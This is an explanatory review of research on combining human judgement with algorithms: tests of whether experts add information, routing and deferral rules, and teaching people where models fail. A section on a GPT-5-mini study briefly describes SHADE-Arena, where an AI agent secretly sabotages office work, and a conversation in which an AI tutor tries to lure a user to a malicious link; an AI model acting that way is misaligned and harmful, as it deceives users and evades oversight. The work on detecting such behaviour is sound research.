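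The researchers paired patients who had the same values for all nine facts, then swapped the two decisions in each pair with a probability of one half. They repeated this 1,000 times. If the decisions reflected only the nine facts and chance, the shuffled versions should have been about as good as the originals. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions beat the real decisions. Among 1,000 pairs, a swap made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. It made no difference in the rest because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

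This result holds no matter how the two kinds of error are weighted, because any swap that changes the number of errors either adds one false alarm and one missed case or removes one of each.

The doctors added this information even though their overall accuracy was low. They admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% had a bad outcome, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the doctors sent home only about 1% of them.

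An informative person can be less accurate for reasons other than caution. Suppose an outcome depends on two quantities. An algorithm measures the first precisely but has no data on the second, while an expert observes both but judges only roughly whether each is high or low. The algorithm may well be more accurate, but adding the expert's opinion of the second quantity would still improve it.

The swapping test can show that doctors add information, but not for which patients. A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), grouped 2,893 of the patients by the nine facts. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients, too few to tell where a doctor's opinion helps.

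### Indistinguishable subsets

X-rays are almost never identical, so Alur and colleagues relax the requirement. They group cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. Let f(X) be a model's prediction from the input X, and let Y be the outcome, both between 0 and 1. A set of cases S is an indistinguishable subset, with tolerance α, if every model f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

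Two quantities between 0 and 1 can have a covariance of at most 1/4, so if α is far below that, no model's predictions rise and fall much with the outcome inside S.

A multicalibrated partition puts every case into exactly one such subset. The models may still be good at telling the subsets apart. For example, one subset might contain patients with a 10% risk and another patients with a 70% risk, but within each subset the models can do little to tell which patients are at higher risk. A case's subset depends only on the input, so each subset is a region.

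Now let H be a person's prediction, also between 0 and 1. Within each subset, fit a straight line γ + βH that predicts the outcome from the person's prediction. The main theorem states that for every model f in the class,

E[(Y − γ − βH)²] + 4 Cov(Y, H)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

where E is the average over the cases in the subset. The line beats every model in the class if 4 Cov(Y, H)² is larger than 2α.

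The proof has two steps. First, a model's average squared error in the subset is

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f) + (E[Y] − E[f])²

The variance of f and the final square cannot be negative, and the covariance is at most α, so the error of f is at least Var(Y) − 2α. Second, the best line has an error of Var(Y) − Cov(Y, H)² / Var(H). Since H lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the line's error is at most Var(Y) − 4 Cov(Y, H)². Combining the two bounds gives the theorem.

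Suppose a subset has 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and a doctor correctly classifies 35 of the ill and 35 of the healthy. The outcome variance is 0.25, and the covariance between the doctor's answers and the outcomes is 0.10. The line fitted to the doctor's answers predicts a 70% risk when the doctor says "ill" and 30% otherwise, which gives a mean squared error of 0.21. If α is 0.01, no model in the class can have an error below 0.23 on these patients, however accurate it is on others.

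The line would predict just as well with a doctor who was right on only 15 of each 50, because it would reverse the doctor's answers. If the covariance is zero, the line gives the person's answers no weight. The theorem depends on whether a person's answers are informative, and the raw answers may need correcting before they are useful.

If the class contains only a few models, one can find indistinguishable subsets simply by grouping cases on which each model's predictions differ by no more than 4α. For larger classes, Alur and colleagues use a boosting algorithm that builds a predictor step by step. Each step finds cases with similar predictions where some model in the class would reduce the squared error, and corrects the predictor there. When no model offers a worthwhile improvement, cases with similar final predictions form the subsets. Such algorithms repeatedly round their predictions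 to a limited set of values, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) points out that the amount of data they need depends on how they round.

### X-rays on which eight algorithms agreed

Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared the algorithms with three other radiologists. Over all 500 images, neither the algorithms nor the three radiologists were clearly better.

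The researchers then clustered the images by the algorithms' yes-or-no answers. All eight algorithms labeled atelectasis as present on 148 images. Because the answers were the same for every image in this group, they had no covariance with the outcome and could not be used to distinguish these patients.

The study gives each radiologist's rate of correct answers for patients with and without atelectasis. The table is calculated from those rates, which imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not.

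| | Right when present (106) | Right when absent (42) | All right (148) | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 0.28 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 0.19 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 0.19 |

Two of the radiologists got one more image right than the algorithms, and the third got nine fewer. The radiologists' advantage appears only in the Matthews correlation, the measure Alur and colleagues used. This is the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no answers and the truth, and by convention it is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer.

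The first radiologist's answers show how both results can be true. When this radiologist said "present", 79% of the patients had atelectasis, and when the answer was "absent", 49% did. The answers therefore help estimate a patient's risk, and fitting the theorem's line to them lowers the squared error to 0.187, from 0.203 for the best constant prediction. But a patient with a 49% risk is almost as likely to have the condition as not, so answering "absent" instead of "present" for these patients hardly changes the number of correct answers.

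Whether these 148 images are a region of human strength therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with the algorithms, the first radiologist avoids 18 false alarms but misses 17 patients with atelectasis. The second avoids 20 and misses 29, and the third avoids 8 and misses 7. The algorithms do better than all three radiologists if missing a patient is 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse than all three if a false alarm is twice as bad as missing a patient.

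The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so Alur and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what doctors who can also examine the patient would add. But the study could also overstate what doctors add, for two reasons. The correct answers came from other radiologists, so some of the apparent information may be a shared habit of reading images. The models were also limited to yes-or-no outputs. An algorithm that outputs "present" for two patients may have given one a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.99, and those probabilities might separate some of the 148 patients.

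The theorem is little help with the other 352 images. If an algorithm labels some images in a group "present" and others "absent", its answers span the whole range from 0 to 1, so the grouping rule guarantees only an α of 1/4, which holds for any group. Alur and colleagues tested four other conditions. For two, at least two radiologists had a higher Matthews correlation than the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. The other two showed a similar pattern, but the data were too limited to establish it.

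### Escape rooms and the choice of models

A person who adds information to eight algorithms might add nothing to a ninth, so Alur and colleagues tried a much larger class of algorithms in a second study. They used 860 photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out. Participants guessed from each photograph whether the group had succeeded, after seeing 0, 4, 8 or 12 examples with the answers. Five algorithms also predicted whether each group had succeeded, using 33 features such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling.

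The best algorithms were at least as accurate as the participants overall. But all five algorithms predicted success for 189 of the photographs. For those photographs, the participants' guesses added information by identifying some of the failures.

The researchers then considered the infinite class of decision trees with up to five successive tests on the 33 features. Boosting over these trees produced a predictor that was right on 72.2% of the photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best set of participants. The predictor divided the photographs into three groups, and within each group the guesses of all four sets of participants still correlated with the outcome.

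This is good evidence that people saw something useful that the predictor had missed, but weaker evidence that no tree could have found it. The predictor gave every photograph a probability close to 0 or 1 even though it was wrong on more than a quarter of them. It had probably fitted its training data too closely, and a tree might still find some signal within the three groups. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm whether the groups meet the formal condition.

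The participants also saw the whole photograph, while the trees had only the 33 features. Posture or facial expression might reveal that a group had failed, and a model that takes the image as input might learn to use the same clues. The result doesn't cover such a model because it is outside the class.

Any finding of this kind depends on the class of models considered. If the class contains only one risk score, all patients with the same score are indistinguishable, and a doctor can add information by noticing a recorded fact that the score leaves out. If the class contains every possible function of the recorded data, only patients with identical records are indistinguishable, and a doctor who tells them apart must know something not in the record. Richer classes support stronger claims, but they split the cases into smaller groups and need more data.

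### Decisions in the emergency department

As a compromise, Alur and colleagues reduced the 669 groups of bleeding patients to seven by boosting decision trees, each with up to three successive tests on the nine facts and the Glasgow-Blatchford score. On 724 held-out patients, doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups, except in the one with the highest risk, where doctors admitted everyone.

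Adding the doctors' decisions lowered the squared error of the predictions from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference too small for the study to establish. The researchers then tried all 2,187 policies that, for each of seven groups, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor.

One policy consulted doctors for only one group of patients and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome and 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for doctors alone. If 42% of patients have a bad outcome, then for every 1,000 patients the policy avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions but sends home about 10 more people who need care. The policy is better than doctors alone only if sending home someone who needs care is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Alur and colleagues note that clinical guidelines require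 such rules to catch at least 99% of bad outcomes, and this policy does not meet that standard.

A much simpler rule, admitting everyone with a score above 2, comes close to these results. It catches about 97% of bad outcomes and admits about 57% of the other patients, without consulting a doctor. These figures come from the full set of 3,617 patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the doctors contributed only a little to this policy's results. The researchers also chose the attractive policies using the same 724 patients on whom they measured them, which tends to make the best policies look better than they are.

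### When the person's decision changes the outcome

These tests assume that a prediction doesn't affect what it predicts. If being in hospital made urgent treatment more likely, doctors' decisions to admit patients would correlate with treatment even if the doctors had no special insight. In the bleeding study, a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

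The problem is greater when a person's job is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swapping test to college advisers at Georgia State University, whose software flagged students at risk. The advisers recorded what they did at 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as recommending career counselling. For five of these actions, the advisers' choice of students was related to the students' later grades or to whether they stayed enrolled, even after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. The advisers' notes often mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances that such data would not include.

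Schechtman and colleagues prove that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of expertise. For example, an adviser might recommend counselling to students who were going to do well anyway, and the recommendations would then be related to the students' outcomes even if the counselling did nothing. Records of past decisions can't show whether someone has this expertise without further evidence about what the action caused.

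### Measuring the value of extra information

The X-ray result depended on how the researchers scored the answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start by stating the payoff for each decision and outcome. They then ask how much an ideal decision maker, who makes the best possible use of what it knows, would gain from a further source:

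added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

Here R is the highest expected payoff, D is one party's decisions, and V is the new source, which can be the other party's decisions. The calculation works in both directions, so it can show what a person and a model each add to the other's decisions.

In a demonstration, Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports with five image models. They took the correct answers from blood tests related to heart problems, so a habit shared among radiologists could not inflate the score as it could in the atelectasis study. For every model, the model and the reports each added information to the other. The researchers also propose checking whether one source scores better under every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A source that does is more useful regardless of how much each kind of error matters.

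People may not use the information in a model's predictions. When the task was to spot faked videos, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the sources together, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. People who had seen the model's predictions made decisions that achieved only about 30% of that value.

Extra information is also harder to use when each case goes to either a person or a model. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a rule for assigning cases generally can't reach the best possible result when the person has information that isn't available to the rule. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of patients who look alike in the data. The doctor has decisive information about half of them and is always right on those, but guesses on the rest, for an average of 75%.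 A rule based only on the recorded data can't separate the two halves, so the best it can do is assign every patient to the model, which gives 80% accuracy. The doctor and model together can reach 90% if the doctor reports when the information is decisive, but the doctor then has to examine the whole group.

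## Assigning cases to people and models

Knowing where a person or a model is stronger only helps if someone turns that knowledge into a rule for handing out cases. The rule also has to consider cost, because human time is expensive and limited. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, study how to divide questions among language models of different sizes. They prove that, under a limit on average cost, the best rule gives each case to the candidate with the lowest value of

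expected error on the case + λ × cost of the candidate

The weight λ converts cost into errors. If costs are in dollars, it is worth paying up to 1/λ dollars to avoid one error. The candidates can include people as well as models, and each person has an error rate and a wage.

Nobody knows the expected error on a new case in advance. The four approaches in the table either estimate it or avoid having to.

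| Approach | What it needs | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional delegation | People who can search the cases and judge the model's answers | The written rules |
| Tree that can defer | Both parties' answers to past cases, and readable features | Each branch and the choice made there |
| Cluster routing | An embedding, and each candidate's error rate in each cluster | The cases in a cluster and the error rates |
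| Learning to defer | Both parties' answers to many past cases | Usually just a score for each case |

### Rules that people write

In conditional delegation, people write rules that define where a model may act before it is deployed. Other cases can go to manual review or to a different model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this on moderating online comments. Reddit moderators already use keyword rules that report every comment containing a certain word. Under conditional delegation, the system reports a comment only if it contains a keyword and the model classifies it as toxic.

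The researchers recruited 240 people online, most with little or no knowledge of moderation, and analysed the results of 234. Each person wrote at least ten keywords. Half worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data, and half with comments from Reddit, which the model had not been trained on. Everyone could search for a word and read comments containing it. In three versions they also saw the model's verdicts, and in the fourth they wrote ordinary keyword rules without a model. Nobody saw the correct labels, so participants had to judge the model by reading the comments.

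Good rules need both precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic, and coverage, the number of toxic comments they catch. To encourage both, Lai and colleagues paid a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments a person's rules reported and deducted 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

On both datasets, the model was more precise when people's rules limited it than when it worked alone. On the Wikipedia comments, the combination also beat ordinary keyword rules in precision and in the measure used to set the bonus. It had no such advantage on Reddit, where the model was much weaker. Even when the model reported only comments it rated very likely to be toxic, 42% of its reports there were false alarms. Some slurs on Reddit were such reliable signs of toxicity that the model's prediction added little. On Wikipedia, the model could often distinguish attacks containing the word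 "you" from harmless uses of it, so even this very common word made a useful rule.

The gain in precision over the model alone is easy to overrate because the rules also reduce the number of comments the model acts on. Suppose the model alone reports 1,000 comments, of which 800 are toxic, and the rules cut this to 400 comments, of which 360 are toxic. Precision rises from 80% to 90%, but 440 toxic comments now go unreported. Lai and colleagues used the bonus measure to compare versions of the task with each other, not with the model alone. The experiment also didn't test whether a moderator would do better than the model on comments outside the rules.

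Participants who saw the words that the model relied on most often wrote rules faster than those who saw only its verdicts. But on Reddit, their rules as a set were less precise than those written by the verdict-only group or by participants who had no model. A model can rely heavily on a word and still be wrong about comments that contain it. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users also put in harmless comments, and 59% of the participants who saw the list made it a rule.

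### Trees that can defer

A decision tree can also state the region as a rule, but a program learns the rule from past cases. Each branch ends in either an answer or an instruction to defer, for example to a person or a stronger model. To choose between answering and deferring, the program needs both parties' error rates in each branch.

In the earlier example of a thousand images, an error tree separated daytime images from night images of lit and unlit roads. Suppose the person gets 15% of each kind of night image wrong.

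| Branch | Images | Model's error rate | Person's error rate | Errors avoided per image given to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 600 | 5% | 20% | −0.15 |
| Night, lit road | 240 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Night, unlit road | 160 | 65% | 15% | 0.50 |

The day/night rule gave the person all 400 night images, but the tree shows that the person is more accurate only on the 160 images of unlit roads. If the model takes the rest, overall accuracy stays at 91% and the person has 60% less work. A tree fitted only to the model's errors could easily miss this, because the model's error rate on lit roads at night is three times its daytime rate.

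The same table shows which images to assign when the person's time is short. If the person can look at only 100 images, all of them should come from unlit roads. This removes 50 errors on average and raises accuracy from the model's 83% to 88%. Picking 100 night images at random would remove only 20 errors. If some images take longer than others, they should be ranked by errors avoided per minute. An image that takes five minutes and avoids half an error on average should rank below one that takes a minute and avoids a fifth of an error.

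### Error rates for each cluster

Cluster routing needs no readable features. The method of Jitkrittum and colleagues, UniRoute, first clusters a large set of questions by their embeddings, without needing the correct answers. It then measures each model's error rate in each cluster on a smaller set of questions with known answers. A new question belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, and goes to the model with the lowest value of

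error rate in the question's cluster + λ × cost of the model

Suppose there are two clusters, one of simple look-ups and one of questions that take several steps, and three candidates with these error rates and costs.

| | Simple look-ups | Several steps | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 6% | 40% | $0.01 |
| Large model | 4% | 15% | $0.10 |
| Person | 10% | 5% | $1.00 |

If avoiding an error is worth $1, λ is 1. For look-ups, the small model scores 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07 and the large one 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so the small model gets them because its score is lower. For questions with several steps, the small model scores 0.41 and the large one 0.25, so the large model gets them. The person scores above 1 in both clusters. If avoiding an error is worth $20, λ is 0.05, and the large model gets the look-ups while the person gets the harder questions. The person takes over the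 harder cluster once an error costs more than $9, because using the person instead of the large model costs 90 cents more per question and prevents an average of one error in ten questions.

UniRoute has been used only to choose between models. In a test with 112 language models, the researchers held back about a third as stand-ins for new releases. Adding a new model required only its answers to the small set of labelled questions. UniRoute did almost as well as a router trained on all the models, including the new ones. The researchers also prove that the accuracy lost by using cluster averages is limited by how far a model's error rate in a cluster can differ from its chance of error on a single question there. Clustering similar questions is therefore useful only if a given model is about equally likely to get each question in a cluster wrong.

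Distribution shift can make the clusters less useful. Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted the router on questions from Chatbot Arena and tested it on a collection of benchmarks. Its best accuracy was 54.5%, against 51.9% for a method that ignored the question when choosing a model. Clusters based on seven yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question needs several steps of reasoning, did slightly better, at 55.8%. People can also inspect such properties more easily than an embedding.

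*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns each cluster of questions to a model. If that model is one of the cheaper ones, a small classifier then reads its answer and passes doubtful questions to a stronger model, never to a person. On 201 test problems in telecommunications mathematics, the system was about as accurate as its strong model alone (67.4% against 67.3%) and took 26% less time per token, the unit of text in which language models produce their answers. Another model in the pool scored 72.4%, but it was too slow for the budget.

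Under a tighter budget, the second check raised accuracy from 58.9% to 64.2%. Sending the same number of questions to the strong model at random would have raised it to 62.5%, and the 1.7-point difference was small enough to be chance. Much of the gain came from letting the strong model answer more questions, and less from choosing which ones it answered.

How time is measured also matters. One model in the pool was about as accurate as the whole system and took longer per token, but its answers were so short that it finished a request in 36 seconds, compared with 194 for the system. Similarly, a doctor may need only two minutes to read a scan, but if the scan waits a day first, a rule based only on working time will underestimate how long the reading takes to arrive.

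### Training a system to decide each case

Learning to defer does not need regions at all. In one simple version, the system gives each past case a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means asking the person, and learns to minimise

Σᵢ [(1 − rᵢ) × model's loss + rᵢ × (person's loss + cost of asking)]

If the model is fixed, training adjusts only the rule for choosing whom to ask. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar train the model and the rule together. The model's mistakes matter little on cases that the system will pass to a person, so training can concentrate on cases that are hard for people.

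Suppose that retraining raises the model's accuracy on the daytime images from 95% to 98% but lowers it on the night images from 65% to 50%. The model's overall accuracy falls from 83% to 78.8%. But if the person takes the night images, the two together get 588 + 340 = 928 images right, or 92.8% instead of 91%. In the earlier pathology example, joint training likewise removed the model's errors in the branch that contained most of the human errors. The drawback is that if the person is away one night, the retrained model will do worse than the original would have.

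Clusters can also improve the training of a system that decides case by case. When several candidates answer a training question correctly, some may have been lucky. *Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the most weight to the candidates that answered the most questions in the same cluster correctly, and no weight to any that got the question itself wrong. The paper uses this method to choose between language models, but people also guess right sometimes, so a similar correction might help when choosing between people.

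### People and GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions

The simplest way to assign each case is to ask a person whenever the model's confidence is low. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues published a test of this method with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. The 1,886 test items came from nine sources and included puzzles, graduate-level science, questions about long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer and its average stated confidence in that answer. Three to five people answered each item without help from the researchers.

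The researchers left out one set of factual questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to choose the confidence thresholds and the other 952 for testing.

| | Items | Share | GPT-5-mini's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the model right | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only people right | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
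| Both wrong | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

The best possible assignment would have reached 77.8% accuracy on the test items. The best rules based on confidence raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%, a net gain of four items. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result neither establishes a gain nor rules one out.

### Why confidence missed the human-only cases

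GPT-5-mini was least confident on the items that people also got wrong, so a rule that sends its least confident answers to people gives them many items they can't solve. Of the 85 items that only people got right, just 9 went to people. The model's average confidence was 0.25 on those 9 and 0.70 on the other 76, the latter not far below its average on items it got right. Since the net gain was four correct answers, people must also have received five items that only the model got right.

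Changing the threshold would not have helped much. Even the best threshold, chosen with the correct answers in hand, would have reached only 69.5%.

The problem is that confidence estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, while the rule depends on whether a person is more likely to be right. If confidence had identified exactly the 296 items that GPT-5-mini got wrong, people would have received those items and got 211 of them wrong too. Confidence was a much better guide for the photographs that Liu and colleagues studied, because people did comparatively well where models were unsure.

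On the three sets about deception, the model's confidence did not even indicate when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or adjusting confidence. With every method, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time. Calibration can't fix this, because it adds no information about which answers are right. The comparison is limited because the researchers had all 20 separate answers for only 30 of the 306 conversations and a single averaged confidence for the rest.

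Asking a model how sure it is may also be a poor way to measure confidence. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a comparison of eight methods for deciding when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Trained classifiers and measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words did better than asking the model. But these methods estimate only the model's errors.

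### Which errors each side made

Measuring how well both people and models do in a region can provide information that confidence lacks. The broadest regions in this study are the datasets themselves, but they are almost useless for assigning work because people did better than models on only one of them.

The differences within the sets looked more promising. The three deception sets made up 19% of the test items but a third of the items that only people got right. On SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does office tasks and may be secretly carrying out sabotage, either people or the model, but not both, were right on 59% of the items. GPT-5-mini scored 57.8% there, while the best possible assignment of items would have scored 79.7%. People detected behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine work, such as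 a payment of the wrong amount.

Across the other sets, people tended to do better on questions that called for intuition or familiar knowledge, while the model did better on those that required finding a detail in a long text, recalling an obscure fact or doing a long calculation.

Xu and colleagues found the patterns by reading the disagreements after they knew who was right, and some of the patterns come from only a few cases. In the set where people caught social manipulation and the model caught technical threats, the two disagreed on just 13 test items. The labels may also have influenced the pattern on SHADE-Arena. The researchers counted a conversation as harmless if the agent had not completed its sabotage, so anyone who noticed a failed attempt and called it suspicious was marked wrong.

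### Two ways of helping people

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people more useful on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They chose 191 such items and used 122 for testing. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came on items the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. The suggestions worked best when they made an answer easy to check, for example by pointing people to something they could look for in a long story.

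Making people more accurate doesn't necessarily make them work better with a model. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, the suggestions raised human accuracy on these items from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the accuracy of the best possible assignment between people and the model fell from 53.3% to 51.6%, probably in part because people's answers became more like the model's. With individual answers, the accuracy of the best possible assignment rose from 49.7% to 53.0%.

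In the other condition, GPT-5-mini divided each item into an average of about nine smaller questions, asked people to answer those where its confidence was below 0.8, and combined the answers into a final one. Individual accuracy was 26.3%, slightly lower than without help. The method seemed to help with search questions that combined several facts, where the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 45% to 55% on 20 items. It also seemed to help with questions about long stories, but there the model answered almost all the smaller questions itself.

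All 17 majority answers on the deception items were wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A division of work can therefore fail before anyone receives a case if the important question is missing from the list.

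The raters in all these tests were members of the public, so the results don't show what specialists could add. They could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their answers may repeat a model's mistakes. On the graduate-level science questions, the correct answer was always the first option, and people chose the first option more often than they did on other sets. Much stronger models than GPT-5-mini now exist. They may get many of the 85 human-only items right and fail on others, so the size of the opportunity and the patterns need to be measured again.

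### An earlier gain in fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of fact-checking. According to Xu and colleagues, the model alone was right 87.7% of the time, people alone 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 points over the model. People were only 7 points behind the model, against 19 in the later study, so sending a case to a person was less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

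The two studies agree more closely on similar tasks. On Xu and colleagues' search questions, the best confidence rules raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost the same gain as in the earlier study, though the difference is only three items out of 180. The later study gives no strong reason to doubt the result for fact-checking, but it suggests that the gain doesn't extend to every kind of task. Jain and colleagues also found that just showing people a model's output often didn't help, and that the form of the help mattered.

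### Paying for human answers

Xu and colleagues' figures also show how expensive a small gain can be. Participants answered about 18 items in 53 minutes at £15 an hour, or roughly 74p per answer and £2.23 for a vote of three. Even with a perfect detector of the model's errors, people would have reviewed 296 items at a cost of about £660 and corrected 85 errors, at nearly £8 each. That is little to pay for catching sabotage but a lot for correcting a trivia answer.

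Some rules require paying for more human answers than they use. Both of the rules that reached 69.3% took the person's confidence into account, which is known only after the person has answered, so they needed a human answer even when they kept the model's. The rule that used only the model's confidence could be applied before anyone answered, but it gained three items instead of four.

Regions make the workload easier to plan. If 16% of images show unlit roads at night, a team that receives 10,000 images a week can expect to send about 1,600 to people. If longer winter nights raise the share to 24%, that rises to 2,400. A team without enough staff for that can raise λ, which sends the cases with the smallest benefit per minute of human time back to the model first. If people can handle only 1,600 images, the model handles the other 800, which adds about 400 errors a week at the error rates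 in the example.

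## Teaching people where to rely on a model

In many workplaces, a doctor or a driver sees every case along with the model's advice and makes every final decision, rather than being assigned only some of the cases. Finding that a model does badly on unlit roads then helps only if the driver knows about it, notices that a road is unlit and ignores the advice. People often follow bad advice, as they did with GPT-5-mini's suggestions in the study by Xu and colleagues.

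### Learning where a model fails

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A person's mental model of that boundary is their belief about in which cases to trust the model's advice. They can base this belief only on features they see, which may not be the ones the model uses.

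To study how people form such beliefs, the researchers had online workers play a game. Objects of different colours, shapes and sizes passed along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The workers could accept Marvin's label or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The defects followed a random pattern that workers had no way to learn, so they could learn only when Marvin failed.

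For one worker, Marvin failed on small circles. The worker soon stopped trusting it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. After learning to avoid those, the worker wrongly trusted it on a small red one again, and it took about 45 rounds before the worker avoided all small circles.

Workers earned more when the errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They earned less when the objects had more features, which left more possible rules to consider.

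Inconsistent errors were even harder to learn. In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin was sometimes right on objects that fitted the rule. But when it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, the share of workers who decided correctly stayed close to half. The payments may explain part of this. On objects that didn't fit the rule, accepting Marvin's label earned 4 cents each in the simplest version but an average of only 1 cent when Marvin also made errors on those objects, so even workers who understood the pattern gained little from trusting Marvin.

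Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones. This may also have removed people who tried to learn and failed, so the results probably overstate how well the average person learns. The day and night images are the hardest kind to learn from, because a driver will often see the model succeed in the dark and occasionally see it fail in sunshine.

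Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing between models partly by how easily people can learn where each one makes errors, even if the chosen model is slightly less accurate. They also cite earlier work in which a new, more accurate version of a model made a team perform worse, because it failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

People who understand when a model fails can sometimes work around the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study with game-playing AIs that researchers had rigged to stop attacking in certain situations. One stopped whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could draw the enemy out of that corner before the AI failed.

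### What people infer from a few answers

Most people see a model answer a few questions and guess how it will do on others, without dozens of rounds of feedback. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. People first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and gave a new estimate.

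For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's second estimate was the same as their first. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey, could usually predict which pairs would change people's estimates. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

People can end up with more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. People might use the first only for arithmetic and see no errors. They might trust the second with all three kinds of question and, if they ask equal numbers of each, get a third of the answers wrong. The second model still solves more problems, so which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

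Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched their actual answers. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a person's estimate that the answer will be right, the score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The researchers then rescaled the average so that the best possible score is 1. The weight α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Each α corresponds to someone who uses the model only if b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

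At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The order at the high threshold is uncertain because the gap is narrow and the scores rely on 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The more robust finding is how close all eight scores are at 99%. At that threshold, almost the whole score depends on wrong answers, and the figures imply that people would give every one of these models a slightly over 60% chance of being right on questions it was about to get wrong. The models date from 2023, and people's expectations may have changed since then, as the models have.

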